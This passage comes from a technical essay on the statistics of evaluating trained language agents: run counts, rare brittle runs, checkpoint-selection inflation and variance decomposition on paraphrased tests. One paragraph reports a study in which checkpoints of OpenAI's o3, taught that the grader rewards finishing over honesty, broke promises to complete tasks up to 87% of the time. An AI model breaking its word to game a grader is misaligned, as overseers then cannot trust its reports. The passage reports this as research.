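### The number of runs for an average or a comparison

If $n$ independent runs have an average score of $\bar{x}$ and a standard deviation of $s$, the standard error of the average is $s/\sqrt{n}$. The 95% interval is

$$\bar{x} \pm t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $t_{n-1}$ comes from the t-distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in $s$ itself. Suppose five agents average 60% on a paraphrased test, with a standard deviation of 8 points. The standard error is 3.6 points and $t_4$ is 2.78, so the interval is about 10 points either way, from 50% to 70%. With three runs and the same standard deviation, it would be 20 points either way.

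A comparison between two recipes needs more runs, because both averages are uncertain. To detect a true difference of $\Delta$ points, each recipe needs about

$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs. Here $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 for the usual 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists. The value of $z_\beta$ depends on the power, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it is real, and is 0.84 for 80% power. With a standard deviation of 8 points and a difference of 10, the formula gives about 10 runs per recipe. A t-test needs 11 or 12, since the team has to estimate the standard deviation from the same runs. Halving the difference to 5 points quadruples the number to about 40.

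The formula needs the standard deviation of the score being compared. In Aissi and colleagues' prompt experiments, the smallest model trained on four formulations had a standard deviation of 4 points on the familiar prompts and 11 on a new one. By the formula, detecting a 10-point difference would take 3 runs per recipe on the familiar prompts and 19 on the new one. A team that planned its paraphrase study from the spread on the original wording could therefore train far too few agents. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of fine-tuned speech models, calculated that its comparisons would need from 1 to 94 runs, depending on the measure and the size of the difference. It describes these figures as accurate only to an order of magnitude because they rest on six runs.

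Published estimates for language models are similarly high. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that they would need 11 runs per recipe to detect a difference of 6.3 points with their Greek reasoning models. Detecting a difference of 3.2 points would take about 40. They chose 90% power; with 80%, the numbers would be 8 and 30. Their estimate of the standard deviation is so uncertain that the 11 could be as low as 3 or as high as 400. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book about reinforcement learning on one or a few GPUs, assumes a standard deviation of 5 points and calculates that detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per recipe, a 3-point gain 44 and a 2-point gain 99.

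A team can sometimes save runs by pairing them, giving both recipes in each pair the same seed and the same sample of training tasks. If the paired scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference and therefore the number of runs the formula gives. The saving is probably smaller in reinforcement learning, because two recipes soon produce different trajectories even from the same seed.

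Bouthillier and colleagues suggest comparing recipes by how often a run of one beats a run of the other. They recommend 75% as the threshold for a meaningful improvement, and calculate that 29 runs per recipe are enough to detect it with a 5% risk of a false positive and a 5% risk of a false negative. If scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8 points, a recipe that wins 75% of the time leads by an average of 7.6 points.

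### When a few runs fail badly

A standard deviation describes a recipe poorly if most of its runs are good and a few are very bad. A standard deviation of 8 points could come from scores that cluster around the average, or from four runs out of five scoring 20 points higher than the fifth. Someone about to deploy a single agent would want to know which pattern the scores follow.

If 20% of runs produced the brittle name matchers described earlier, which solve 20% of paraphrased tasks, and the other runs solved 90%, the average would be 76% and the standard deviation 28 points. No run would score near 76%, and a normal distribution with that average and standard deviation would put about a fifth of the runs above 100%.

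A small experiment may also miss the failures entirely. If a share $q$ of runs is brittle, the chance that at least one of $n$ runs is brittle is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

With $q$ = 20%, a single run has a 20% chance of producing a brittle agent, and five runs have a 67% chance of producing at least one. In the other 33% of five-run experiments, all the agents score about 90%, so the t-interval is very narrow and misleading. It takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a brittle agent.

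| Training runs | Half-width of the 95% interval, if the measured standard deviation is 8 points | Chance of at least one brittle run, if 20% are brittle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 20% |
| 2 | 72 points | 36% |
| 3 | 20 points | 49% |
| 5 | 10 points | 67% |
| 10 | 6 points | 89% |
| 14 | 5 points | 96% |
| 20 | 4 points | 99% |

Rarer failures take more runs to detect. A team needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that affects 10% of runs, and 59 for one that affects 5%. Five good runs rule out only failure rates above about 45%, at 95% confidence. Showing that a new recipe fails less often takes even more runs. To distinguish a failure rate of 20% from one of 5% with 80% power, a team would need more than 70 runs of each recipe. Most teams can't do that many runs, but they can still find out whether failures are common.

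### Advice from reinforcement learning

Researchers who train simulated robots met these problems before language agents were common. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson and colleagues trained a simulated runner ten times, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and compared the groups' averages. A t-test gave a p-value of 0.0016, as if the groups came from different algorithms. But there are 126 ways to split ten runs into two fives, and some of them will usually look significant, so this result shows that a false difference can occur but not how often. Henderson and colleagues did not recommend a fixed number of runs, and pointed to power calculations like the one above.

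In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) worked through such a calculation. They trained two versions of an algorithm five times each and found a difference that was not statistically significant. Given the spread they had measured, a test with five runs per version would miss a true difference of that size 51% of the time, and a test with ten runs per version would miss it 19% of the time. They then trained each version ten times, and the difference was clearly significant. Their calculation uses a one-sided test, which checks for a difference in only one direction and so needs fewer runs than the two-sided test used above.

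Colas and colleagues also measured how often tests detect a difference that does not exist, by repeatedly drawing two groups from 42 runs of a single algorithm. With small groups, Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads, was wrong slightly more often than the intended 5%. A bootstrap test, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed scores, was wrong about 10% of the time. They therefore prefer Welch's test and advise against the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs.

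In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues examined comparisons based on a few runs per task. According to Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, these comparisons were so unreliable that intervals and robust averages became the recommended practice. Intervals suit paraphrase studies well. Robust averages are risky when the extreme scores come from brittle agents, because they reduce the influence of those scores. For example, the median of five runs would not change if the lowest-scoring agent failed completely.

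*CRAX* (2026), which presents a set of simulated control tasks, used 20 seeds to check what fewer would have missed. With three seeds, the intervals for the competing methods overlapped through most of training, so the methods could not be ranked. The average interval shrank from about 40% with three seeds to 22% with five, and the paper concludes that using more than five brings little improvement on most tasks. But its main results use ten, and on the hardest tasks the interval was still about 30%. Five runs may be enough for a rough average on an easy task but too few to rule out occasional failures.

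These agents all learned from random starting weights, and fine-tuned language agents may vary less. In *DAGent*, a research agent with eight billion weights had a standard deviation below 1.6 points across three training seeds, and one of the two algorithms scored higher than the other with every seed. Three runs per recipe can be enough when the difference between recipes is large compared with the spread between runs, but the spread on paraphrases is unknown until it is measured.

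### What repeated training costs

The usual objection to repeated training is that it takes too much computing. Kim and colleagues report the computing time for agents like those discussed here. Training an agent with 1.5 billion weights for ALFWorld took 50 GPU-hours on A100s, which are data-centre GPUs, with GRPO, 53 with GiGPO, 70 with StraTA and 94 with PPO. Training an agent with seven billion weights for ScienceWorld took 160 GPU-hours with GiGPO. Each run used two GPUs, so the run that took 50 GPU-hours finished in about 25 hours.

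Ten runs each of GRPO and GiGPO at the smaller size would therefore take 1,030 A100-hours, or about $2,100 at an assumed price of $2 an hour. That is more than twice the 427 A100-hours that Kim and colleagues spent on training. Testing all 20 agents once on the whole of ALFWorld-Para would add about 184 hours on a cheaper consumer GPU. Many laboratories could easily afford this. With seven billion weights, ten runs of each of two recipes would take about 3,200 hours if both used as much GPU time as GiGPO.

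Some of the compute for more training runs could come from the testing budget. Kim and colleagues ran all of their models on ALFWorld-Para three times, and one pass took about 100 A100-hours and 249 hours on consumer GPUs. The A100-hours in the second and third passes would have been enough to train four more GRPO agents with 1.5 billion weights.

The objection is harder to answer for much larger models, because a laboratory training its largest model may be able to afford only one run. It then has to rely on cheaper experiments or limit its claim to the model it trained.

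### Cheaper substitutes

Training smaller models is the simplest way to save compute. For 800 A100-hours, a team could train 16 GRPO agents with 1.5 billion weights or five GiGPO agents with seven billion. If one run in five is brittle at both sizes, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the 16 small agents is brittle, and a 67% chance for the five large ones. But the failure rate may depend on size, and small agents provide only indirect evidence about large ones. The ranking of algorithms can also change with size. When Kim and colleagues ranked algorithms by how readily their agents picked up an object that the instruction named with a synonym, the order reversed between the two model sizes, though they tested only one agent for each combination of algorithm and size.

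Training on less data saves time too, but it can exaggerate the spread between runs. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), four classifiers trained on all the data scored between 86.8% and 86.9%, while two trained on a fifth of it had a standard deviation of 1.6 points. Using that standard deviation to plan the full experiment would have led to far more runs than necessary.

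Many agents are trained in several stages, such as imitation followed by reinforcement learning, and a team can save money by repeating only the last. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for one of its methods and notes that the resulting spread does not cover all the stages. If the shared earlier stage produced a model that relies on matching names, every repeat of the last stage would start with that weakness.

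The spread in scores between runs of the last training stage can also depend on the starting model. *PRIOR* (2026) used GRPO to train a vision-language model to use tools, starting from two differently fine-tuned versions with three seeds each. The standard deviation of the final scores was 0.19 points for one starting model and 1.08 for the other. With only three runs per starting model, a ratio that large would appear about 6% of the time even if the true spreads were equal, so the evidence is only suggestive.

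Whether this substitute is good enough depends on what the next user will do. Someone who starts from the same published model inherits its earlier training stages unchanged, so those stages don't need to be repeated. The same applies to pretraining, which almost no fine-tuning study repeats. One exception, *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026), fine-tuned from three separately pretrained copies of each base model. A team that plans to build its own base model needs this kind of evidence, because repeatedly fine-tuning one base model doesn't show how much results vary between pretraining runs.

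Low-rank adapters such as LoRA greatly reduce the computing resources each run needs. In the subliminal learning study, about 1,094 combinations of model, task, trait and seed took roughly 518 hours on consumer GPUs, or about half an hour each, including generating the training data and testing. But those were short supervised runs, and agents that learn by acting in a simulator take much longer to train.

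A spread measured with adapters may not apply to other training methods. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) compared LoRA with a method that optimises an image given to the model. On a tool-use task, three runs of the image method ranged from 68.4% to 83.2%, with a standard deviation of 7.4 points, while the LoRA runs stayed within 1.6 points. LoRA is not always that stable, as the Greek reasoning models also used it and varied more. The numerical format of the weights can also affect the spread. Verma found that the standard deviation with four-bit weights was about a third of that with the usual sixteen-bit weights, which cut the number of runs needed for one comparison from 56 to about 7. A team that will use the four-bit version can therefore make fewer runs, but those runs don't show how much the sixteen-bit version varies.

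Pilot runs provide an estimate of the standard deviation for planning the main experiment, but the estimate from a small pilot is often too low. Colas and colleagues give the example of a five-run pilot whose estimate is 40% too low, which is not unusual. A team relying on that estimate would plan 7 runs per recipe when it needed 17. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 pilot runs, and more runs in the main experiment than the formula gives.

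Twenty pilot runs would cost more than most entire studies of language agents. A smaller pilot can expose bugs in the training code and show whether the spread between runs is closer to 2 points or 20. Pilot runs can count towards the total if they use the final recipe and the team fixes the total before comparing the recipes. If the team instead keeps adding runs until the difference becomes significant, its false positive rate will be much higher than 5%.

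## Choosing checkpoints without inflating the result

A training run usually saves many checkpoints, and the team must choose which one to test. If the team chooses based on scores, the reported score can be several points too high even when all the checkpoints are equally good. Paraphrased tests make this worse, because a run's score on reworded tasks can keep changing after its score on the original wording has settled.

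### How the paraphrase score moves during a run

Suppose a household agent solves 90% of tasks in the original wording at step 800, 91% at step 900 and 90% at step 1,000. Its weights are still changing, because it still fails some tasks and each new batch of attempts leads to another update. If no training instruction contains the word "cup", an update can change how the agent responds to "cup" without affecting the reward. Its scores on the paraphrased version might be 72%, 58% and 66% at the same three steps. A team would then report a paraphrase gap of 18 points if it stopped at step 800 and 33 points if it stopped at step 900. Readers who see only one of these figures cannot tell how much the stopping point affected it.

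Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) found in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* that BERT classifiers' accuracy on MNLI followed a smooth curve during training, while their accuracy on HANS and on a set of sentence pairs about numbers swung widely, sometimes from one checkpoint to the next. They traced the swings to similar test items, because a model tends to change its answers to such items together. At the end of training, the standard deviation across ten runs was 3.8 points on the number pairs, compared with 0.3 if the answers to different items had varied independently. Paraphrased tests have the same weakness when many items share one substitute name.

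More recent language models also change during fine-tuning, although the tests here varied more than just the wording. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on worked solutions and tested it during training. Its average on six benchmarks outside mathematics peaked at 55.3, then fell to 51.1 by the end of supervised training. Over the same period, its average on mathematics rose from 59.7 to 62.5.

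*RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) reports a similar early peak on unfamiliar tasks. Some of the later fall may be an artefact, because the researchers took the highest score as the peak, and even a flat but noisy curve falls after its highest point. But the model's loss on the unfamiliar material also rose steadily, which a lucky score at one checkpoint cannot explain. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), however, cites work in which performance on unfamiliar tasks first fell and then recovered, so a team cannot assume that stopping early makes an agent more robust.

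Two scores can also move in opposite directions during reinforcement learning. Verma mentions a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (Zhao, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that vision-language models became more accurate with further training, but their answers agreed less often with their written reasoning.

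Højmark and colleagues found a much larger change between an early and a late checkpoint of one run of OpenAI's o3 model. Using invented documents again, they taught one copy of each checkpoint that the automated grader rewards finishing the task over honesty, and another copy the reverse. At the early checkpoint, the first copy broke a promise in order to finish a task 40% of the time and the second 24%. At the late checkpoint, the rates were 87% and 9%. None of these studies tracked a paraphrase score, so it is still unknown how much current language agents change between checkpoints on reworded tasks.

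### How much picking the best adds

Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 60% on the paraphrased version, and a team tests each one on a separate set of 150 episodes. The random error in each score has a standard deviation of 4 points, so the highest of the ten scores will be about 66% on average. If the team reports that score, it will overstate the agent's success rate by about 6 points on average.

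For $k$ checkpoints with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected excess is

$$\sigma \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,k\,\phi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{k-1}\,dz$$

$\phi$ is the standard normal density, and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability of a value below $z$. The factor $k\,\phi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{k-1}$ is the probability density for one error being $z$ while the other $k-1$ are smaller. With ten checkpoints the integral is 1.54, so the excess is 1.54 × 4 = 6.2 points. It is 2.3 points for two checkpoints, 4.7 for five and 7.5 for twenty.

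Checkpoints from one run rarely have independent errors. Teams usually test them on the same episodes, and neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights, so they tend to pass and fail the same items. If every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, each error has a part that all the checkpoints share and a part of its own. The shared part shifts every score equally, so it doesn't affect which is highest. The excess depends only on the separate parts, whose standard deviation is $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$. For ten checkpoints, it falls from 6.2 points to 4.4 when $\rho = 0.5$ and to 1.9 when $\rho = 0.9$.

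When checkpoints differ in true success rate, picking the one with the highest score tends to find a better one, but its score still overestimates its true success rate. If the true success rates and the independent errors both have a standard deviation of 4 points, the highest of ten scores is on average 8.7 points above the checkpoints' true average, and half of that lead is due to error.

Testing the chosen checkpoint on new episodes removes the inflation, because the errors there are independent of the choice and as likely to lower its score as to raise it. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured this inflation in 75 training runs, most of them on mathematics, with 10 to 31 checkpoints each. They chose the best checkpoint on one half of the test questions and compared it with the last checkpoint on both halves.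 The chosen checkpoint led by 1.33 points on the half used for choosing and by 0.05 on the other half.

The best and worst checkpoints in a run typically differed by 3.5 points, which is only weak evidence that some were better than others. On a test of 1,319 questions, ten equally good checkpoints with an expected accuracy of 75% would differ by about 3.7 points from best to worst by chance, if their errors were independent.

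Choosing the best checkpoint inflates the result most when the test is small. Verma found that a ranking based on 36 questions changed when the test grew to 500. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error is 8.3 points with 36 questions and 2.2 with 500. The best of ten equally good checkpoints would score about 13 points too high on the small test and 3 on the large one, again assuming independent errors.

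### Four selection rules

A score estimates something slightly different under each of the common rules for choosing a checkpoint.

| Rule | What the paraphrase score estimates | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Last checkpoint, with the length of the run fixed in advance | The robustness of a model trained for that long | The run may end during a brief dip or rise |
| Best on the original wording | The robustness of a model chosen without using paraphrases | The paraphrase gap looks too large if the team reports the same original-wording score it used for choosing |
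| Best on development paraphrases | The robustness of a model chosen with the help of paraphrases | The recipe has an unfair advantage over recipes whose checkpoints were chosen without paraphrases |
| Average over a window fixed in advance | Typical robustness during that part of training | No single model has this score, and the average hides any swings |

The last checkpoint is a reasonable default. When Chang and colleagues chose checkpoints by accuracy on separate validation questions, the chosen ones scored 0.01 points lower than the last ones across 81 runs (95% interval −0.27 to +0.24). Checkpoints chosen by validation loss scored 0.76 points lower than the last ones in the original 75 runs. However, these tests resembled the training data, and real differences between checkpoints may be larger on paraphrases.

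Choosing a checkpoint by its score on the original wording does not bias its paraphrase score if the two tests have independent errors, but it can inflate the gap between the two scores. If the highest of ten original-wording scores is 6 points too high, an agent with a true gap of 20 points appears to have a gap of 26. Choosing on the final paraphrased test makes the gap look too small. The team can avoid both distortions by measuring both scores again on fresh episodes after choosing.

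Development paraphrases can help find a more robust checkpoint. Zhou and colleagues chose BERT checkpoints using either MNLI or 80% of each special test, then measured accuracy on the remaining 20%. Using the special tests raised average accuracy from 61.6% to 64.3% on HANS and from 41.1% to 48.2% on the number pairs. Both parts of each test probably contained the same sentence patterns, so the gain on new patterns could be smaller. The standard deviation between runs fell only from 1.6 to 1.5 points on HANS, and it rose from 0.9 to 2.7 on another test.

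Averaging over several checkpoints makes a result depend less on any one of them. *Signal and Noise* (2025) reports that averaging benchmark scores over several pretraining checkpoints made it easier to predict from small models which larger model would score higher. Prediction accuracy rose by 2.4% on the average of 30 tasks. A team that wants a model to deploy can instead average the weights, as *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) does with the latest 2 to 20 checkpoints. The resulting model needs its own test because its score may differ from the average of the checkpoints' scores.

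The rule for choosing a checkpoint can reverse a conclusion. In *PARETORSI-GYM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), AI agents selected training data for small language models in five subjects over five rounds. After each round the agent saw scores on one set of benchmarks, and a second set stayed hidden until the end. When Claude Code selected data for Qwen3-4B-Base, the model from the last round averaged 0.7 points below the starting model on the hidden benchmarks. The model from the round with the best visible scores averaged 1.7 points above it. Choosing the best round for each subject by hidden scores gave a gain of 2.8 points.

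The gain of 1.7 is a fair estimate for the chosen model, because the hidden scores were not used to choose it. Wang and colleagues point out that the gain of 2.8 does not correspond to any model that could be deployed. It also includes luck from picking the highest scores. In seven of their nine combinations of agent and model, the round with the best visible scores was not the last. But each round trained on newly selected data, so these results do not show how much scores change within an ordinary training run.

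Someone who only needs a good model to release can pick the checkpoint with the highest score. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes two reinforcement learning runs whose checkpoints passed between 14 and 19 of the 19 items on a small benchmark. Each released model had the highest score in its run. Each run also had consecutive checkpoints that passed at least 18 items, which makes it less likely that the highest scores were isolated flukes. But the highest score is a poor estimate of how well the released model performs.

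### Reporting the best seed

The same calculation applies to a team that trains several agents and reports the best one, but more of the best agent's lead is real. Suppose the true scores of a recipe's agents have a standard deviation of 8 points, and each test adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 4. The highest of five scores will be about 10.4 points above the recipe's average. On a fresh test, that lead will shrink only to about 8.3 points, because the agent really is better than most. Someone who trains a single agent with the same recipe should still expect only the average score.

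Picking the best run also hides failures. If one run in five produces a brittle agent, an experiment with five runs will produce five brittle agents only about one time in 3,000. The rest of the time, the best of the five will almost always look robust.

A best-of-five score is legitimate if the recipe also has the user train five agents and keep the one that scores best on development paraphrases. A rival recipe then needs the same number of attempts. If a team reports the best of ten seeds for its own method and the best of three for a baseline, its method will appear to lead by about 6 points even if the two are identical, given the same variation between runs and the same test error.

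### Testing throughout training

In *Using reinforcement learning to learn how to play text-based games*, Zelinka tested the paraphrased version every 8 or 16 episodes. Regular tests like these show whether the paraphrase score is still rising, falling or swinging when training ends, which a single final test cannot show. Averaging the results, as he proposed, also makes the outcome depend less on one lucky checkpoint.

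The average is easiest to interpret if the team fixes the window before it sees any scores. An average over the whole run includes early checkpoints, when the agent had barely learned the task, so a recipe that learns slowly looks less robust than it eventually becomes. If the team watches the curve and stops when the score is high, it is again picking checkpoints for their high scores. It can avoid this by watching scores on development paraphrases and saving the test paraphrases for the checkpoints that its rule selects.

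Even a perfectly chosen window describes only one run. All its checkpoints share the same starting weights and early discoveries, so they may all have the same weakness. Let $\sigma_b$ be the standard deviation between runs and $\sigma_c$ the standard deviation of the independent fluctuations around a run's own average. The average of $m$ checkpoints from one run then estimates the recipe's average with a standard error of

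$$\sqrt{\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_c^2}{m}}$$

If scores have a standard deviation of 8 points between runs and 4 within a run, testing ten checkpoints from a single run instead of one lowers the standard error only from 8.9 points to 8.1. Training five agents and testing the last checkpoint of each lowers it to 4.0. A team that tests several checkpoints from each of several runs should first reduce each run to one figure, using the same rule for all of them, and then calculate the spread between those figures.

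Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring What Matters*, keep seeds and checkpoints separate in this way. Their method reduces the number of responses that must be scored to compare checkpoints by leaving out those whose scores would cancel. They tested it on three collections of models without pooling them. One contains the final models from three training seeds for each of two base models. Another contains checkpoints from short training runs at steps 2, 8 and 32, and the third contains checkpoints from three longer GRPO runs at steps 10, 50 and 250. They do not count repeated sampling from the same model as another training seed.

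The GRPO experiment used 64 prompts to choose a checkpoint and 64 others to test it. Of 72 choices made with different sampling methods and budgets, 71 matched the checkpoint that did best on a larger, independent test. This is good evidence that repeated sampling would lead to the same choice. It is much weaker evidence of which checkpoint would be best in a fourth training run, since all 72 choices came from the same three runs.

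## Separating differences between trained models from evaluation noise

When a team tests one model from each of several training runs, evaluation noise adds to any real spread in the models' scores. The team can estimate the true between-run variance by subtracting the variance that noise alone would produce from the observed variance of the scores.

Suppose a team trains five household agents with the same recipe and tests each on 200 episodes in the original wording and 200 paraphrased ones. Half of the paraphrased episodes replace object names with synonyms, and half rephrase the goal as a question. The table gives invented success rates.

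| Agent | Original wording | Object synonyms | Goal as a question | All paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 66% | 96% | 81% |
| 2 | 91% | 72% | 76% | 74% |
| 3 | 89% | 44% | 60% | 52% |
| 4 | 90% | 90% | 68% | 79% |
| 5 | 90% | 28% | 60% | 44% |
| Average | 90% | 60% | 72% | 66% |

The agents look interchangeable on the original wording. On the paraphrases their scores have a standard deviation of 16.9 points.

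### The parts of a score

A score on one trained model is the recipe's average plus a run effect plus noise. A test with several wordings needs two more terms. For the model from run $r$ and wording $p$,

$$y_{rp} = \theta + b_r + w_p + c_{rp} + e_{rp}$$

Here $\theta$ is the recipe's average over runs and paraphrases. The run effect $b_r$ is how far run $r$'s model is above or below $\theta$, averaged over paraphrases. The paraphrase effect $w_p$ is how much easier or harder paraphrase $p$ is than average for the recipe's models. The interaction $c_{rp}$ is how much better or worse run $r$'s model does on paraphrase $p$ than expected from those two effects, and $e_{rp}$ is evaluation noise.

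Agent 4 scored 90% on the synonyms. The recipe's average is 66%, the agent is 13 points better than average, and synonyms are 6 points harder than average, so the first three terms predict 73%. The other 17 points are interaction and noise. Noise would typically account for only about 3 of them, so most must be interaction.

Because of this interaction, two agents can have nearly the same average but opposite weaknesses. Agents 1 and 4 score 81% and 79%, but agent 1 fails a third of the synonym episodes and almost none of the questions, while agent 4 has more trouble with questions. If retraining produced agent 4 instead of agent 1, the overall score would barely change, but the failures would affect different users. Agent 4 would lead by 24 points on a test with only synonyms, and agent 1 would lead by 28 on a test with only questions.

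Recent work on prompts uses similar statistical models. *Brittlebench* (2026) divides the variance in a model's answers into item difficulty, sensitivity to prompt changes, and variability between runs, but its runs are repeated tests of a fixed model. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, includes interactions between items and prompts. Neither paper has a term for retraining, so a study of training recipes has to add one.

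A single attempt at each task cannot separate an interaction from noise. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, has one score for every combination of conditions, so it treats its highest-level interaction as part of the error. The same problem affects agents. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, a coding agent called DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt. In five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. The agent therefore solved more than a third of the tasks in some attempts and failed them in others without any rewording, so one failure on a paraphrased task is weak evidence that the wording caused it.

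### Subtracting the noise

If an agent's true success rate is $p$, its score over $n$ independent episodes has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 200 paraphrased episodes, the standard error is about 2.8 points for agent 1 and 3.5 for agent 3. Averaged over the five agents, the noise has a variance of 10.1, or a standard deviation of 3.2 points. The measured scores have a variance of 284.5, so the estimated between-run variance is 284.5 − 10.1 = 274.4, which gives a standard deviation of 16.6 points. (Subtracting the standard deviations would give 13.7, which is too low.) Almost all of the spread in scores on the paraphrases reflects real differences between the agents.

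For the original wording, the five scores have a variance of only 0.5, but noise alone should produce about 4.5, so the estimate is −4.0. Because a variance cannot be negative, researchers usually set such an estimate to zero, as *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* does.

The agents' true scores may differ even though the estimate is zero. If those scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, five runs of 200 independent episodes each would give an estimate of zero or less about 29% of the time. The data do rule out a spread close to the 16.6 points on the paraphrases.

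### What five runs can establish

The standard error of the average paraphrase score is 16.9 divided by the square root of five, or about 7.5 points. The 95% t-interval for the recipe's average paraphrase score runs from about 45% to 87%. The paraphrase gap averages 24 points, with an interval of about 3 to 45 points. This recipe's agents very probably do worse on the paraphrases, but the team cannot say whether the typical loss is slight or severe.

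The five agents solved 660 of 1,000 paraphrased episodes. Pooling these episodes and treating them as independent gives an interval of 63% to 69%, which is about seven times too narrow because the independent samples are the five training runs, not the episodes.

Five runs give an even poorer estimate of the spread. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a measured standard deviation of 16.9 points is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 10 to 48. If the team had trained only agents 1, 2 and 4, it would have found an average of 78% and a standard deviation of 3.6 points, and noise would explain most of that spread.

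The t-interval also gives little information about how a sixth agent would score. Three agents score between 74% and 81% and the other two between 44% and 52%, so none is near the average of 66%.

### What the between-run figure includes

The 16.6 points combine two kinds of difference. Some agents handle paraphrases better in general, and some happen to do well on one of the two kinds tested. The second difference, called an interaction, does not average out with only two kinds of paraphrase. Analysis of variance separates the two differences by comparing how much the agents' averages differ with how much their strengths change from one kind of paraphrase to the other.

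| Source of variation | Estimated standard deviation | What reduces its effect on the average |
|---|---|---|
| Run | 12.7 points | More runs |
| Kind of paraphrase | 4.8 points | More kinds of paraphrase |
| Interaction of run and paraphrase | 15.0 points | More runs or more kinds of paraphrase |
| Noise in a single episode | 43 points | More runs, kinds of paraphrase or episodes |

The interaction is as large as the general difference between agents. If the team cares only about synonyms and questions, 16.6 points is the right figure for the spread between runs. If these two stand for many kinds of rewording, the agents' averages over all of them would probably differ less, with a standard deviation nearer 12.7 points. Estimates from five agents and two kinds of paraphrase are very rough, especially the one for the kind of paraphrase.

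For $R$ runs, $P$ kinds of paraphrase and $n$ episodes with each combination, the average has a variance of

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{R}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{P}+\frac{\sigma_c^2}{RP}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{RPn}$$

where the four values of $\sigma$ are the standard deviations in the table, from top to bottom. Adding episodes shrinks only the last term. In the example, the standard error for paraphrases in general is 8.3 points, and ten times as many episodes would lower it to 8.2.

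Messing uses an equation of the same form for tests of fixed models. In simulations, the usual 95% intervals became less reliable as the number of items grew, because they narrowed while the error from the choice of prompt or automated judge stayed the same. In two applications, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that included every source of error.

Wording is not always a large source of variance. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four versions of the prompt, and the terms involving the prompt explained 2.7% of the variance. Those versions didn't change the content of the questions, so they were a milder change than renaming objects.

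### When all the runs share test items

The noise formula above assumes that each agent attempts its own random sample of tasks. In a well-designed comparison, all the agents attempt the same tasks, so the formula overestimates the noise in the differences between them.

If every agent always solved the same 180 of the 200 original tasks and always failed the other 20, each would score exactly 90% every time, although the formula predicts a standard deviation of 2.1 points. A milder version of this consistency would explain why the five scores on the original tasks are so close together. If episodes were independent, five equally good agents would have scores that close only about 2% of the time.

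In Bjarnason and colleagues' data, DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 31.4% of 500 tasks when run with a simple program called nano-agent. Over ten repeats on the same tasks, its score had a standard deviation of 1.0 point, less than the 2.1 points given by the formula for independent tasks.

Repeating the test measures the noise directly. Suppose the team tests its five agents again on the same paraphrased episodes and they score 79%, 76%, 55%, 78% and 45%, changes of −2, +2, +3, −1 and +1 points. Each change contains the noise of two tests, so the estimated noise variance is the sum of the squared changes divided by twice the number of agents, or 19/10 = 1.9. This gives the noise a standard deviation of 1.4 points instead of 3.2. Because the agents' scores are so spread out, the estimated standard deviation between runs rises only from 16.6 to 16.8.

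But repeating the test does not show whether the 200 tasks were unusually easy or hard. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls variation from the choice of tasks "data noise" and variation in a model's answers to a fixed question "prediction noise". Data noise shifts all the agents' scores together, so it hardly affects the spread between them, and training more agents does not remove it from their average. In the example, allowing for the choice of tasks would raise the standard error of the average from 7.5 to at most about 8.3 points.

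Testing two models on the same items makes it possible to detect smaller differences between them. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half of the problems must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant if their results are treated as independent. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging many answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4. These figures apply to two fixed models, and comparing two training recipes would also require accounting for variation between training runs.

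### Jordan's estimator

Researchers faced this problem with image classifiers before agents. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained a small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. After 64 passes over the training data, the models averaged 94.42% accuracy on the test photographs, and the best exceeded 95%.

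Jordan split the test photographs in half and picked the quarter of the models that did best on one half. On the other half, those models beat the average by only 0.02 points, so their higher scores on the first half were mostly luck.

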